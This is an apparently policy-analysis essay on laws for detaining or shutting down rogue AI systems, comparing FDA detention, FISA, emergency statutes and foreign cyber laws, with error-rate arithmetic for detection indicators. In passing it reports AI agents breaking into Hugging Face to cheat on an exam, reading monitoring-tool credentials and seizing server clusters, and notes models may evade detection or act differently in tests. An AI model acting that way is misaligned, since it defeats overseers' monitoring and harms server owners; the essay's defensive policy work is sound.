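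The low standard was easier to accept because detention is short. It lasts up to 20 days, with 10 more if the FDA needs time to start a court case, and then ends automatically. An owner who wants a hearing must ask within four days, and the FDA holds any hearing it grants within two days, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Adopts Final Rule Authorizing Broad Authority to Detain Food*. The FDA needs stronger grounds for more severe measures. To suspend a food facility's registration, which stops it from distributing any food, the agency must find a "reasonable probability" of death or serious harm to health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Food Recalls and Other FDA Administrative Enforcement Actions* (2014).

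### Surveillance first, a judge within seven days

FISA deals with urgency differently. Its emergency clause keeps the normal standard of evidence but lets the government go to the judge afterwards.

Normally, a judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that such a power or agent is using, or is about to use, each phone line or other facility to be monitored. In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorise the surveillance first, after reasonably determining that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must tell a judge at the time and apply for an order as soon as practicable, within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop after seven days, or earlier if the judge refuses or the government has obtained the information it sought. If no order follows, the government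 generally can't use what it learned as evidence in any proceeding.

A law on rogue AI could copy several of these features. Requiring separate findings on urgency and on the facts would stop officials from using the emergency route just because it is easier. The government would lose the power automatically if it did nothing, so it would have a reason to go to the judge promptly. The words "about to be used" show how a trigger can cover the near future, which the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency clause does not.

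However, seven days would be too long for an AI hold, because a company that loses its servers for a week may lose its customers, while a person under secret surveillance can carry on working. The judge in a FISA case also hears only from the government, so the check depends on an honest and complete application. In 2024 Congress ordered the Attorney General to write procedures for ensuring that applications aimed at Americans are accurate and complete. A company that officials have cut off will notice at once and can give the judge its side.

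Another FISA provision covers a foreign target who turns out to have entered the United States. Surveillance may continue for up to 72 hours if stopping would pose a threat of death or serious injury, but it must end once nobody reasonably believes the threat exists. An AI hold should end on the same condition. If the operator of a suspicious agent proves after three hours that it is part of an authorised penetration test, officials should have to release it then instead of holding it for the full 48 hours.

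The FDA's approach suits the first hours of an incident, when there is little evidence, and FISA's suits the days after. In July, it took only four days to trace an anonymous attack to a named company. A law could therefore let officials impose a short hold based on fairly weak evidence and require a judge to apply a higher standard before they may extend it.

### Why one accurate alarm is not enough

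The first evidence will often be an alert from monitoring software that has detected an indicator, a pattern such as an AI agent copying its own files to a new server. Because rogue systems are so rare, even a very accurate indicator can produce alerts that are nearly all false.

Suppose that one AI system in a million is rogue, and that an indicator flags 99% of rogue systems and 0.1% of the others. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Among a million systems, the indicator will almost certainly flag the rogue one, along with about 1,000 legitimate ones, so a flagged system has only about a 0.1% chance of being rogue.

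A second, equally accurate indicator whose mistakes are independent of the first one's would wrongly flag only about one of those 1,000. That leaves two suspects, one of them rogue. Each flag multiplies the odds that a system is rogue by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%).

| Independent indicators that all flag the system | Legitimate systems flagged, per million | Chance that a flagged system is rogue |
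|---|---|---|
| One | About 1,000 | About 0.1% |
| Two | About 1 | About 50% |
| Three | About 0.001 | About 99.9% |

Three alarms together are close to proof, as in the table, only if their mistakes are independent. A penetration test might set off all three, because it scans networks, uses odd logins and runs code on many machines. Three monitoring tools might also read the same faulty log. Suppose half the legitimate systems that set off the first indicator also set off the second, and half of those set off the third. About 250 legitimate systems would then set off all three, and the chance that a flagged system is rogue would be about 0.4% instead of 99.9%.

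Nobody could fully test whether the indicators are independent. If three independent indicators would all wrongly flag only one legitimate system in a billion, an agency would have to monitor about three billion legitimate systems, without all three indicators flagging any of them, to confirm that rate with 95% confidence. In practice, an agency can take evidence from unrelated sources, such as the victim's server logs, the cloud host's billing records and the developer's own account of where its model is running.

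The 99% figure may also be too optimistic, because a rogue system might try to avoid detection. In July, the agents read the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool.

The starting odds that a system is rogue are much higher when an official is investigating a victim's complaint than when scanning a million systems, most of them harmless. If one in 100 reported intrusions came from a rogue AI system, a single indicator would raise the probability from 1% to about 91%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a human hacker's software looks more like a rogue AI system than a shop's chatbot does, so the indicator would make more mistakes. Even so, a trigger that begins with a victim's complaint can rely on much weaker indicators than one that scans every system.

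### Comparing a mistaken stop with the harm prevented

The probability at which an official should act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability, calculated above, that the system is rogue, *C* the harm done by stopping a legitimate system, and *L* the harm that stopping a rogue one would prevent.

If the official acts, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because the cost arises only if the system was legitimate. If the official does nothing, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

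*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *L* is $100 million and a short hold on one company's machines costs $50,000, the official should act at any probability above 0.05%. If a shutdown of a widely used model costs $200 million, the official should act only at a probability above 67%. These figures are also illustrative. The second threshold is more than 1,000 times the first, so one standard of evidence can't suit every measure.

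The FDA made a rough estimate of *C* in 2004. It calculated that detaining food would cost at most $50 million a year, assuming that it ordered 223 detentions and that 48% of the food turned out to be fine. That is about $470,000 for each mistaken detention. The 48% was the share of detained imports that the FDA later released, which the agency used as an upper limit on how often it would be wrong.

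Taken literally, the rule would allow a short hold on the basis of a single indicator, which gives a probability of about 0.1% that a system is rogue. Officials would then hold about 1,000 legitimate systems, at a total cost of $50 million, to stop one rogue system from doing $100 million of damage. The holds would prevent more damage than they cost, but no court would call a 0.1% chance reasonable suspicion. Each of those 1,000 companies could fairly object that the government had almost no evidence against it in particular.

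The rule also assumes that an official who doesn't act now never will. Often the official could instead spend an hour checking a second indicator, and *L* should then be only the harm the system would do in that hour. If that harm is $1 million, the threshold for the $50,000 hold rises to about 5%, and the official should check first. The threshold also rises, to about 0.5%, if the system has already copied itself elsewhere and a hold would prevent only a tenth of the $100 million.

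Very large estimates of harm cause the opposite problem. If an official claims that a system could do $1 trillion of damage, the rule would justify the $200 million shutdown at a probability of 0.02%. That would be correct for a real trillion-dollar threat, but hardly anyone can check such an estimate during an emergency, so an official who wanted to shut a company down could justify it by claiming a large enough harm. It is safer for the legislature to do the weighing in advance and set a fixed standard for each measure.

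Lawmakers can also lower *C*. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator stop a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. Stopping one agent disrupts much less than stopping the whole account, so weaker evidence can justify it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the AI Kill Switch Act's framework begins with slowing a model down. The draft also mentions moving operations that depend on the model to a backup system or an earlier version. A hospital with a tested backup would lose far less from a mistaken shutdown than one without.

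Officials are less likely to take *C* seriously if somebody else bears it. The FDA accepts no liability for the cost of storing food it detains, so private parties have to pay. If an AI law did the same, careless holds would not affect the agency's budget.

A sensible set of standards would require more evidence than the cost rule does for small measures and about as much for large ones. A short hold on the machines involved should require reasonable grounds to believe that the system is rogue, defined as specific recorded facts about that system, even if they don't make it more likely than not. A longer shutdown should require at least "more likely than not", and something closer to clear and convincing evidence if millions of people use the model. Destroying copies should always require clear and convincing evidence, because nobody can undo it.

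### When software acts before an official

Some attacks may move too fast for any official to decide in time. The July attack was slow enough for a person to intervene, but later systems may need only minutes. Software would then have to impose the first hold, and a law that requires "reasonable grounds to believe" must specify whose belief counts.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, suggests automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidental loss of control, like the rules that pause trading when a stock market falls. When an AI system is deliberately working against people, he prefers measures that officials authorise and verify step by step. But officials would have to know what the system was trying to do before choosing between the two, and in July it took weeks to find out. It would be more practical to choose by how disruptive a measure is, so that software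 may impose reversible holds that cause little disruption and only people may order anything more serious.

An official could form the belief in advance. The Secretary could make a written finding that there are reasonable grounds to believe a system is rogue if it sets off certain indicators on an unwilling victim's network. The software would then apply that finding whenever it imposed a hold. Courts have accepted something similar for searches. In *United States v. Grubbs* (2006), a judge had decided in advance that the arrival of a particular package at the suspect's home would justify a search, and the Supreme Court upheld the warrant, which took effect only once the package arrived.

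Section 702 of FISA is a closer example. As it stood in the U.S. Code (2011), it required the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to certify their targeting procedures to a court. The procedures had to be "reasonably designed" to limit surveillance to people whom officials reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The court reviewed the general method instead of each target. A court could review AI indicators in the same way if the agency submitted the indicators' error rates and the kinds of legitimate system they tend to flag as rogue.

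Certifying the indicators would be difficult. An agency can estimate how often an indicator wrongly flags legitimate systems, because there are plenty to observe. But to be 95% confident that the indicator catches at least 99% of rogue systems, the agency would need to test it on about 300 of them without a miss. The agency doesn't have 300 rogue systems, so it would have to simulate them, and Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests. A certificate should therefore state what the tests covered, and should lapse if later alarms are wrong more often than the agency predicted.

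An advance finding can't take account of facts that nobody foresaw, so the automatic hold should end after a few hours unless an official reviews the evidence afresh and confirms the hold. The FDA's detention orders are a good precedent because the officer who has reason to believe that the food violates the law signs each one, which gives a court somebody to question.

An official's confirmation means little if there are too many alarms to examine. If a single indicator flagged 1,000 legitimate systems and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 500 hours, and tired officials would start approving alarms without reading them. Requiring two independent indicators would leave about one mistaken alarm. The official also needs evidence to examine. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws make developers report incidents but don't specify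 what evidence they must keep. An AI hold should therefore preserve the machine's memory and logs first.

People can also underestimate a threat, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June when they advised that the tests could continue. Under a rule that lifts a hold without confirmation, the same advice would have released the agents. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before dealing with the threat puts everyone back where they started. Automatic expiry carries this risk, but a hold that lasted until someone proved the system harmless would be worse, because legitimate companies would stay cut off whenever an official was slow or busy. The law can reduce the risk by allowing a new hold if new evidence appears.

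The strongest legal objection to this is that a monitoring tool's score is not a belief. A tool might report that a system is "97% likely" to be rogue, but that number depends on the examples its makers used to develop it. If half of those examples were rogue but only one in a million real systems is, a system that scores 97% has only about a 0.003% chance of being rogue. An official can also change their mind after hearing an explanation, such as "that is our own penetration tester", while the software can take the explanation into account only if someone has designed it to.

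People have long formed beliefs from instruments that have no beliefs of their own. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can provide probable cause if a genuine organisation has tested and certified the dog, unless the defendant produces evidence that it is unreliable. It is enough that the officer knows what the alert means; the dog doesn't need to understand the law. A certified indicator could work in the same way, provided that the official knows its error rate in practice and the company that has been cut off can challenge that figure.

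The statute should therefore treat a score as evidence for a belief and specify whose belief counts. The belief of the official who signed the advance finding should count until someone confirms the hold, and the confirming official's belief should count after that.

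## Statute, executive order or emergency declared in advance

The drafter must put the chosen standard of evidence into a legal instrument. An American president can sign an executive order in an afternoon, or declare a national emergency to activate powers that Congress has already granted in other laws. A new statute takes much longer because it must pass Congress, but only a statute can give officials powers over private systems that they don't already have.

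### What an executive order can do

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president could use one to name the official who decides whether a system is rogue, require agencies to rehearse, and have government lawyers draft orders and warrant applications in advance. The president could also tell every federal agency to disconnect a particular model within the hour, because the government controls its own computers.

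Government contracts extend the reach of an executive order a little. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) say in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that courts would probably uphold an order that put AI safety conditions into all AI-related federal contracts. Such an order could require companies that sell AI to the government to build shutdown controls, but it would not bind companies with no government business.

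An executive order cannot create new power over private property. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court blocked the seizure in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution authorized it. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) identifies Congress as the main source of a president's emergency powers. An order to seize or disconnect a private company's servers would face the same objection unless a statute authorized it. The government could reply that the Constitution lets a president repel a sudden attack. A court might agree in a catastrophe, but an official with an hour to decide could not count on that.

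Many companies would cooperate without a legal order. Hosting contracts usually let a cloud company suspend an abusive account, so a phone call from the right agency might be enough. But a host might refuse because it doubts the evidence or fears a lawsuit from the customer, and the government would then need legal authority to compel it.

An older way to handle emergencies is to act without legal authority and seek forgiveness afterwards. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) describes how presidents in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often did this, risking impeachment and personal lawsuits, and left Congress to approve the action or cover the costs later. An official who stopped a dangerous AI system this way might also be forgiven, but would need help from hosts and network operators, who have not agreed to run the same risk and would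 have every reason to hesitate in the first hour.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### Where existing law stops

Bullock and colleagues surveyed eleven areas of existing American law that might support a system for tracking and licensing advanced AI, and concluded that a comprehensive one would require new legislation. Stopping a single dangerous AI system is a smaller task, and some of the same laws might help with it.

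The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government contracts ahead of other work and collect information from industry. Officials could use it to make a cloud or security company put containment work first. Biden's reporting requirement relied on this Act, and critics objected that the Act is about production, "not restriction". Bullock and colleagues thought the objection weak, but they were discussing a duty to report, and the objection would be stronger against an order to switch something off.

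Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 looks more like a kill switch. Once a president has proclaimed a national emergency, it allows the government to close or take over radio stations and other devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away. The literal wording might cover many modern computers, though not servers that communicate only through optical fibre. Nobody has used the section this way, and Bullock and colleagues doubt that courts would allow it. The next subsection covers wire networks, which is closer to what an official would want, but it requires the president to proclaim a state or threat of war.

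Search warrants are the most promising existing route to direct action. In April 2021 the FBI used one to delete "web shells", small programs that let hackers back in, from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's email software. The owners had not consented, and many did not know they had been hacked. A judge can approve a warrant by telephone, so the procedure need not be slow.

A warrant depends on probable cause to believe that somebody has committed a crime, and computer-crime law applies to people. In the first hours of an attack, a judge could reasonably suspect that a human was behind it. But the government's case for a warrant would weaken as investigators found more evidence that the system was rogue and no human was behind the attack.

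Export law has a similar limit. It worked against Anthropic in June because there was a company to obey the letter.

### The two emergency Acts

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency but does not define "emergency". The president must publish the declaration and name the powers to be used, though a later order can name more. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice of renewal in the preceding 90 days. The Congressional Record (2026) repeats this rule each time Congress receives such a notice.

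When presidents declare an emergency, they most often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

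A rogue AI system could easily fail both of IEEPA's foreign tests. Suppose a model escapes from a laboratory in California and runs on rented servers in Virginia. The threat began in the United States, and the model and servers may have no foreign owner. If the model moved to servers in Germany, the government would have a better argument on both points, but it still could not use IEEPA to switch those servers off. It could use IEEPA to stop American companies from doing business with the German host, which might pressure the host within days.

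IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". Bullock and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the exemption would cover sending a model's weights abroad.

### The cyber emergency of 2015

On 1 April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity in Executive Order 13694. It is the closest thing the United States has to a standing emergency for rogue AI, meaning one that a president keeps in force so that its powers are ready. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) renewed it in March for the eleventh time, with a one-sentence justification that the activities continue to pose an unusual and extraordinary threat.

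The original order let the Treasury freeze the assets of people responsible for serious attacks. It covered attacks with the "purpose or effect" of harming important networks, so officials did not have to prove the attacker's intent, and the same wording would suit an AI trigger.

Later presidents used the same emergency for other purposes. In 2021 Trump relied on it to order rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers. Biden's 2023 order also sought reports on foreigners who rented enough computing power to train an advanced model, and the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules in January 2024. A declaration about hackers had become the legal basis for monitoring AI development without a new law from Congress. Supporters of standing emergencies can call this useful flexibility, since cloud services are an obvious place to look for both threats.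 It also resembles how "associated forces" grew out of the 2001 authorisation for war.

The emergency would still have been of little use in July 2026. It covers activities "originating from, or directed by persons located", wholly or substantially outside the United States, and in June 2025 Trump limited its sanctions to foreign persons. OpenAI's agents were American software, and no foreigner was directing them. On 16 July nobody outside OpenAI could have known that, so officials would have had to find out who was responsible before they could tell whether the emergency applied.

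*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which participants played senior national security officials during a huge cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. Participants preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they had to know who was responsible before choosing a diplomatic or military response. Officials don't need to know this to disconnect an infected server, but a law that required them to establish foreign origin first would delay that step too.

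Even a foreign attack might fall outside IEEPA if nobody controls the attacking software. In 2022 the Treasury relied partly on the cyber emergency to sanction Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Some of its programs ran automatically on a public blockchain, and nobody could alter or remove them. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that IEEPA did not let the government block those programs, because nobody could own them and they were therefore not property. That argument is weaker for a copied AI model, which runs on machines that somebody owns. Even so, a law built around the property of foreign persons is poorly suited to software that nobody controls.

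### Emergencies that last, and the case for readiness

Congress passed the 1976 Act after its committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. President Carter declared the oldest emergency under the Act in November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis, and it was still in force in June 2026.

It is an extreme case, but long emergencies are normal. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June. Going by the notes on each, about 50 were still in force, and 24 of those were more than ten years old. The median age of those in force was between 8 and 11 years, depending on whether orders that extended an earlier emergency are counted. A September 2025 update by Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies that had invoked IEEPA, of which 46 were continuing.

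Emergencies last partly because ending one is much harder than renewing it. Congress first gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled this kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983. Congress must now pass a resolution that the president can veto, so it needs two-thirds of both chambers to end an emergency the president wants to keep. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, adds that courts often decline to review a declaration because they consider it a political question.

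Critics on the left and right make much the same complaint. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*, from a free-market advocacy group, objects that declarations outlive the crises meant to justify them. Diamond's main example is the energy emergency that Trump declared on the first day of his second term. Its stated reason was a shortage of energy, but the administration used it to promote fossil fuels while trying to block wind farms.

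A president who declared a standing AI emergency to prepare for a rogue system could also use it for industrial policy. According to Diamond, a declaration unlocks nearly 100 provisions whose only condition is that an emergency exists. One removes limits on the president's power to direct investment under the Defense Production Act, and Congress would struggle to take that power back.

The defence of standing emergencies is that some threats are permanent and a government can't prepare for them overnight. Foreign hackers were still a threat after 2015, so it would be odd for the government to give up its sanctions every spring because the threat had become familiar. Casey and colleagues report that some scholars defend IEEPA more generally because it lets presidents carry out the will of Congress quickly. Congress has often told presidents to use it.

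That defence is stronger for slow preparations than for a rapid response. Rules that make cloud companies identify their customers take years to write, so a long-running legal basis helps officials have them ready before an attack. But the declaration itself is short and a president can sign it in minutes, so keeping one in force saves very little time during an attack. Officials lose far more time establishing the facts, finding the machines and deciding what they are allowed to do to them. Congress could also support the slow preparations with an ordinary statute, which would not activate any other powers.

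Standing emergencies can lapse by mistake. The Brennan Center notes that one of the Iran emergencies technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late.

### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs.

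The government had relied on the words "regulate" and "importation". The majority answered that "regulate" does not normally include the power to tax. It is one of nine verbs in the provision, including "block", "nullify" and "prohibit", and none is about raising revenue. No president had found a tariff power in the Act in almost 50 years.

Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices went further and applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. They refused to make an exception for emergencies, and Roberts repeated a warning from the 1952 steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The three liberal justices reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the text and saw no need for the doctrine. Roberts's position on emergencies therefore lacked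 a majority, although the doctrine itself has majority support in earlier cases.

The ruling does not reject emergency action in general. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were a real emergency or how far the power to "regulate" imports extends. Prohibiting a foreign host from dealing with Americans is much closer to the Act's verbs than taxing imports is. A two-day hold on a few machines is also a far smaller measure than tariffs that the government expected to reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

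A president who wanted to shut down a widely used American model would be asking a court to read a new and very large power into an old statute. A vague new law would raise the same problem. A clause that let officials "take any necessary action" against dangerous AI might not authorize deleting a company's model or closing a data centre. The drafter should name each of those measures and state the conditions for using it.

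### Three ways to arrange the power

A legislature can wait for the event and have someone declare an emergency, keep an emergency permanently in force, or pass a statute containing a trigger that officials can use whenever its conditions are met. The AI Kill Switch Act takes the third approach.

| Design | What must happen before officials act | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
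| Emergency declared after the event | The president declares it and names the powers | No extraordinary power exists in quiet times | Delay, and a need to fit the event to old laws |
| Standing emergency | Officials apply powers already unlocked | Rules and staff are in place | Tends to become permanent and unlocks unrelated powers |
| Statute with a built-in trigger | Named officials make findings about the event | The power can match the threat | Congress must foresee the threat and agree on the words |

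The one real advantage of waiting for the event is that a declaration attracts public attention and makes the president responsible for it. But declaring an emergency can be slow. President Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, whereas the July agents took under 13 hours to gain control of several server clusters.

A built-in trigger also gives courts factual conditions to check, whereas a judge has very little to examine when a statute requires only that a president has declared an emergency. Diamond cites a Trump-appointed judge who, applying a law with factual conditions, blocked the administration from taking control of National Guard troops in Oregon because the president's finding was "simply untethered to the facts". The constitutional right to a hearing is separate and applies to all three designs.

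Three existing laws already use built-in triggers for attacks on computers or infrastructure. None of them mentions AI.

### The American grid emergency

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015. It defines a "grid security emergency" as the occurrence or "imminent danger" of any of four events that seriously threaten the electricity grid. These are a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm, and a malicious act that uses electronic communication to disrupt the devices or networks the grid depends on.

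The president must identify the emergency in a written directive or determination to the Energy Secretary, and promptly notify Congress. The Secretary may then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid, with or without notice or a hearing. An order lasts at most 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it for up to 15 days at a time, but each time the president must find in writing that the emergency continues or the measure is still needed.

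This is a good model because "imminent danger" covers the near future, the president has to confirm each extension, and the trigger does not depend on who carried out the attack. But the word "malicious" is awkward for AI. The July agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an exam, and a lawyer could argue that nobody involved had any malice. "Unauthorised" would be safer.

The power is much too narrow for most of the test cases. The Secretary can give orders only to the grid's reliability organisations and to owners, users and operators of important electrical infrastructure. The Secretary could tell a utility to isolate its control systems from an AI attack. If the attacking model were in a data centre, the Secretary might order the local utility to cut its power, by arguing that this would protect the grid. That argument is untested, and it would fail if the model were attacking hospitals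 rather than the grid. No president used section 215A in its first nine years, so there is no record of how it works.

### Australia's powers to step in

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has allowed the government to intervene in serious cyber incidents since 2021. The home affairs minister must be satisfied that an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect critical infrastructure. There must also be a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system capable of a practical and effective response.

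The minister can then authorise three increasingly intrusive measures. Officials can demand information from a company or direct it to act, for example by disconnecting a server. As a last resort, they can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to enter the company's systems and do the work itself. A direction to act requires a finding that the company is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the incident. Direct intervention also requires the agreement of the prime minister and the defence minister. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

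Amendments in late 2024 extended the first two measures to all kinds of serious incidents, including floods and physical sabotage. Direct intervention is still limited to cyber incidents.

The "unwilling or unable" test is the most useful part for a drafter. It would have left OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute to stop their own agents, while letting the government intervene if they had refused or failed. The Act also covers some data centres and cloud services, so it might reach a copied model running in one.

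The Australian Act was written to protect the victims of an attack, and it does not let officials strike back at the attacker. If a rogue model were attacking an Australian hospital from a small hosting company that fell outside the Act, the Signals Directorate could help defend the hospital's computers but could not enter the hosting company's. The Act's definition of a cyber incident is also a problem, because it treats access as unauthorised when a person is not entitled to cause it. A court would probably find that some person, such as whoever first launched the AI system, had caused its actions, but an official should not have to make that argument during an attack.

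### Japan's power over the attacking server

Japan passed its active cyber defence laws in May 2025 and is bringing them into force in stages through 2027. One part changes the law on police powers and takes as its starting point the computer an attack is coming from.

Specially designated police officers may act when they find traffic or data used, or suspected of being used, in a cyberattack. The need must be urgent because serious harm to life, health or property could result if nothing is done. The officers can order the server's administrator to take the necessary steps over the network, or take those steps themselves. If the server is abroad, only national police officers may act, and they must first consult the foreign minister.

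The police normally need advance approval from a new, independent five-member commission. When there is no time to ask, they may act first and notify the commission afterwards. The commission can then recommend changes but cannot undo what the police have done to the machine.

The package also gives the armed forces a role against exceptionally sophisticated attacks, but only if people outside Japan are responsible. Like the American cyber emergency, this power is flawed because it would not cover a system that nobody was directing.

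| | US grid emergency | Australia | Japan's police power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, in writing | The home affairs minister, and two more ministers for direct intervention | An independent commission, afterwards if there is no time |
| Whose machines officials can reach | The grid's owners, users and operators | Critical infrastructure, including some data centres | The server used in the attack, whoever owns it |
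| A copied model on rented servers with no owner | Only if it threatens the grid | Only if the host or its systems fall under the Act | Yes, if the harm is serious and urgent |

The Japanese police power best fits a system with no operator. The officer has to identify a harmful server, which may be possible within hours from the victim's logs, but can establish later who built the software and what its goals are. The law also explicitly covers bystanders' machines, which cause most of the difficulty in direct action. The police can give an administrator they are able to reach the chance to act first, but the law does not require them to.

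Japan's safeguards are less convincing for very fast attacks. "Suspected" is a low standard for entering an innocent company's server. If most AI incidents leave no time for prior approval, the exception will become the usual procedure, and the commission will mostly review operations after they end. An American statute could borrow the server-based trigger and strengthen the rest. Australia's "unwilling or unable" test would require officials to turn to the host first whenever they could reach it. The reviewing body should also be able to end a hold still in effect, which the Japanese commission cannot do by recommendation alone.

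Such a statute would not settle whether the government may act on servers abroad. Consulting the foreign minister satisfies Japan's own procedure for an operation on a foreign server, but it does not give Japan the consent of the country where the server is located. An American law would have the same gap, so the government would have to reach agreements with other countries before an attack.

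## What courts require when government acts before a hearing

A statute that lets federal officials disconnect a company's servers before a hearing must satisfy the Fifth Amendment, which bars the federal government from depriving anyone of property "without due process of law". Courts normally take this to require some kind of hearing first, but they have long made an exception for urgent danger. Two of the leading cases concern spoiled poultry and coal mines.

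### The Chicago poultry case

In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone bad. A city ordinance required them to seize and destroy such food "forthwith". When the company refused, the inspectors stopped its entire business until it complied. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months, which gave the city plenty of time to hold a hearing.

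In *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance that let inspectors seize and destroy unfit food without a prior hearing. The justices thought a legislature could reasonably omit the hearing, partly because someone would have to guard the food until it took place. The owner could sue afterwards, and the inspectors would lose unless they convinced a jury that the food had been unfit to eat.

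The Court called the closure of the warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company's lawyer had set the point aside, so the remark is not a ruling. The distinction still matters for AI, because isolating the machine that an attack comes from is like taking the barrels, while closing a data centre to put pressure on its owner is more like closing the warehouse.

The Court's practical reason for letting officials destroy the poultry hardly applies to a captured model, because a disconnected drive costs almost nothing to guard. The decision therefore may not justify destroying the model without a hearing.

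### Stop orders for coal mines

Congress passed the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act in 1977, five years after a coal-waste dam collapsed at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, killing 124 people and leaving 4,000 homeless. The Act has a stop-work provision that is closer to an AI hold. The Interior Secretary must stop a mining operation immediately if a federal inspection finds that a violation puts the public in immediate danger, or that the operation is causing, or can reasonably be expected to cause, significant and imminent environmental harm.

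A district judge thought these criteria too subjective, noting that one company had suffered heavy losses from three stop orders before getting them overturned. The judge also gave the Secretary 24 hours to answer a company's request for relief, instead of the five days the Act allowed. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court reversed both rulings.

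The Court relied first on the danger, since protecting public health and safety is one of the oldest reasons for acting without a hearing. It then examined the Act's criteria, which treat a danger as imminent if one can reasonably expect it to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before anyone can correct it. The justices found this specific enough to control what officials do and reduce mistakes, and if anything more specific than wording they had accepted before, such as "dangerous to health".

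The Court's third reason was prompt review. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief at once and go to court if the Secretary refused. A stop order also expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the site. The Court treated the three overturned orders as evidence that the appeals process worked, but said that a pattern of abuse might lead to a different result.

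An AI statute could borrow the Act's definition of imminence and require officials to find that a system will probably do serious harm before its operator can stop it. The harm need not be physical, because *Hodel* covered environmental damage and the Court cited an earlier case about failing savings associations. A continuing takeover of other people's servers would probably qualify if the statute named it.

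A company's best reply is that the mine inspectors had more evidence. They had visited the site, found a violation and judged a physical hazard that engineers understand, whereas an official reading a victim's server logs may have done none of these things. Requiring the official to record specific facts about the machine would partly answer this objection.

The AI Kill Switch Act's appeal route would probably survive a general challenge, since it also gives the Secretary five days to respond. But a 48-hour hold could end before the Secretary responds. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a hearing, but ruled in his favour because he might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided his appeal. A short hold therefore needs a reviewer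 who can lift it within hours.

### Why "high-stakes context" invites a challenge

Courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it lets officials enforce it however they like. A phrase such as "high-stakes context" is vulnerable on both grounds. It surely covers a model that reads hospital scans, but it's unclear whether it covers one that screens job applicants or trades shares. The AI Kill Switch Act's draft gives critical infrastructure as an example, which helps only a little because other settings may also count.

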